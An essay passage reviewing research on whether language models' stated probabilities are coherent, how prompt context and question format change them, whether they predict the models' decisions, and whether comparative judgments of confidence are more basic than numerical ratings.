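Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about next-day stock returns for 100 stock-date pairs. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 claims that can be built from them, each in a separate session. The average profit was 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. At those averages, a gap of 0.4 percentage points guarantees the order of two claims for GPT-OSS-120B, but the gap must be about 40 points for Mistral Small 3.2.

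The models differed far less in accuracy. Their Brier scores, the average squared distance between each probability and the outcome, ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216 (lower is better). More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a forecaster's probabilities can be consistent with one another and still be far from the outcomes.

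### The effect of asking about claims together

GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when it gave all 14 probabilities in one reply. Irrelevant notes in the prompt made it less coherent. The two that did so most were an optimistic note and one from someone who admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70%. The model gave the same answer in all five runs for 95% of the questions, so random variation wasn't the main cause of the incoherence.

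Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that context had a similar effect on questions about future events. They tested three models on 30 groups of related claims. When the models answered in separate conversations, more than half of the groups allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When they answered within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one group in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. These figures count every violation equally, so they don't show how many were large.

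A model with its earlier numbers in context can make the next one fit them, as GPT-5 may have done with Trump's and Biden's chances, so coherent answers within a conversation are weak evidence that the model had coherent probabilities beforehand. A comparison also puts two questions in one prompt, while the experiment with 14 question sets collected ratings one question at a time. Some of the advantage of comparisons could come from presenting the questions together.

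The form of the question also affects the stated probabilities. When Li and colleagues asked Jev, the decision model that returns probabilities, about each of three mutually exclusive labels separately, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. Asking which of the three applied, instead of asking about each one, changed a label's probability by an average of 0.09.

Reasoning can remove some of these errors. Filbry and colleagues had models revise their probabilities as evidence arrived, in a guessing game about animals and in an invented world of proteins. Without reasoning, the models soon departed from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. With reasoning, newer models came close to the correct probabilities when an exact formula existed. When the correct answer required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro needed to run code as well as reason. Reasoning didn't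 help GPT-4o compare its own answers, but that task had no formula to apply.

### Does a stated probability predict other answers?

If a number expresses a model's confidence, it should predict the model's choices. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested this in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game with hidden roles, and predicting which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher result.

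They used 500 cases per setting and 16 prompts per case. Three prompts asked how likely the claim was, and one of these asked for an exact probability. The other 13 asked for decisions. For each case, the researchers fitted one hidden degree of belief, *z*, and assumed that

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β ln(*z* / (1 − *z*)),

where P is the probability that the model takes a given action. The values of α and β depend on the prompt, and β must be positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes the action more likely.

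One value of *z* per case was enough to predict the most capable models' answers well. In tests on held-out answers, the researchers ranked about 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the improvement over chance that came from using all the model's other answers.

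The decisions also show how models use their confidence. For example, a bet might win $2 if a patient has kidney disease and lose $1 otherwise. A player who cares only about average winnings should accept if the probability of disease is above one third. The researchers also described equivalent decisions by stating the threshold directly or by giving the penalty for each of the two possible errors.

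Weaker models used different thresholds for the three descriptions and often needed more confidence to accept a bet. The strongest models mostly avoided this. But even in weaker models, a higher *z* made the action more likely under each description. These models seem to rank the cases similarly under every description without applying a single probability scale. Smolin and Wilder conclude that such models can have degrees of belief that aren't probabilities.

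That is some support for treating the ranking of cases as more stable than the numbers assigned to them. Each prompt concerned only one patient, though, so this doesn't test pairwise judgments about which of two patients is more likely to be ill.

A single probability also doesn't show how easily a model's belief changes. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) studied this in 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. It estimated belief from each model's internal activity instead of asking for a number. A claim counted as stable if the model's support for it stayed high when the claim was combined with others the model didn't reject. For example, a model might support "Oslo is in Norway" as strongly as "Paris is in France" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo less stable.

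The estimated probabilities were almost never exactly coherent, but the typical adjustment needed to make them so was small, between 1.5 and 6.2 percentage points depending on the subject. The researchers then matched claims with equal support and challenged the model's answers three times. Support for the less stable claims changed more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 of them, so the evidence is weaker than that count suggests. If the effect is real, two claims can tie in a ranking of confidence even though the model's support for one changes more than its support for the other when a user objects.

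Smolin and Wilder also sampled several lines of reasoning about the same case and found that about half of the variation in the model's final probabilities depended on which reasoning it had written. A rating from one run and a comparison from another may therefore disagree because the model reasoned differently, even if both formats measure the same thing.

### Is comparative confidence more basic?

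Comparisons could have an advantage over single ratings because a model has a precise hidden confidence number and rounds it when reporting. Suppose its confidence in three answers is 0.93, 0.91 and 0.88, and it reports all three as 0.9. The ratings tie, but comparisons can recover the order. In that case, comparisons would only be an easier way to measure the number. Their advantage therefore fits some philosophers' view that degrees of belief exist only because of comparisons, but doesn't establish it.

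Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, offer a more direct test. They reasoned that if a model's confidence ratings and its choices between questions draw on the same hidden confidence, training it on one should improve the other. They sampled many answers to each question and used the agreement among those answers to create training examples. Some versions of GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B learned to give better ratings, some learned to pick the question they were more likely to answer correctly, and some learned both.

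Training GPT-4.1-mini on ratings raised the AUROC of its ratings by an average of 17 percentage points on new questions from the same sources, although its answers were no more accurate. Training on one format didn't reliably improve results on the other, but training on both produced broader gains.

This result counts against the simplest version of the shared-confidence view, in which both answers come from one signal and training improves that signal. It doesn't show that the model has two separate kinds of confidence. Before training, the ratings clustered around numbers such as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. If training mainly taught the model to spread its ratings out, it would improve AUROC by breaking ties, but it wouldn't improve comparisons, which had no ties to break. Learning to choose between questions also needn't teach a model which number to write. The result gives no support to the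 idea that ratings are based on comparisons either, since better comparisons didn't reliably lead to better ratings.

Comparisons aren't always more accurate, either. Lehmann and colleagues found that models ranked rivers and cities better through their own numerical estimates than through direct comparisons. A plausible explanation is that text on the internet often gives the length of a river but rarely gives a realistic number for someone's confidence in an answer. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that models give poor confidence ratings because they have seen few such examples. If so, the better format depends on what a model has learned to express, and neither format has to be more basic.

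The evidence so far favours the view that comparison is an easier way to measure, at least for confidence in answers. This view explains why comparisons clearly beat single ratings but have little or no advantage over repeated ratings, which also break ties. It also fits the finding that a single stated probability successfully predicts the best models' decisions.

A better experiment would separate the effect of the response format from the other differences. It could show a model two questions with its answers and ask for either a choice or two ratings, using the same number of calls and both question orders for each format. If the ratings did as well as the choices, seeing the questions together would explain the advantage. If the choices did better only where the ratings tied, the explanation would be that the ratings are too coarse. The strongest evidence against the shared-confidence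 view would be a model repeatedly choosing one question in both orders while giving the other a much higher rating.
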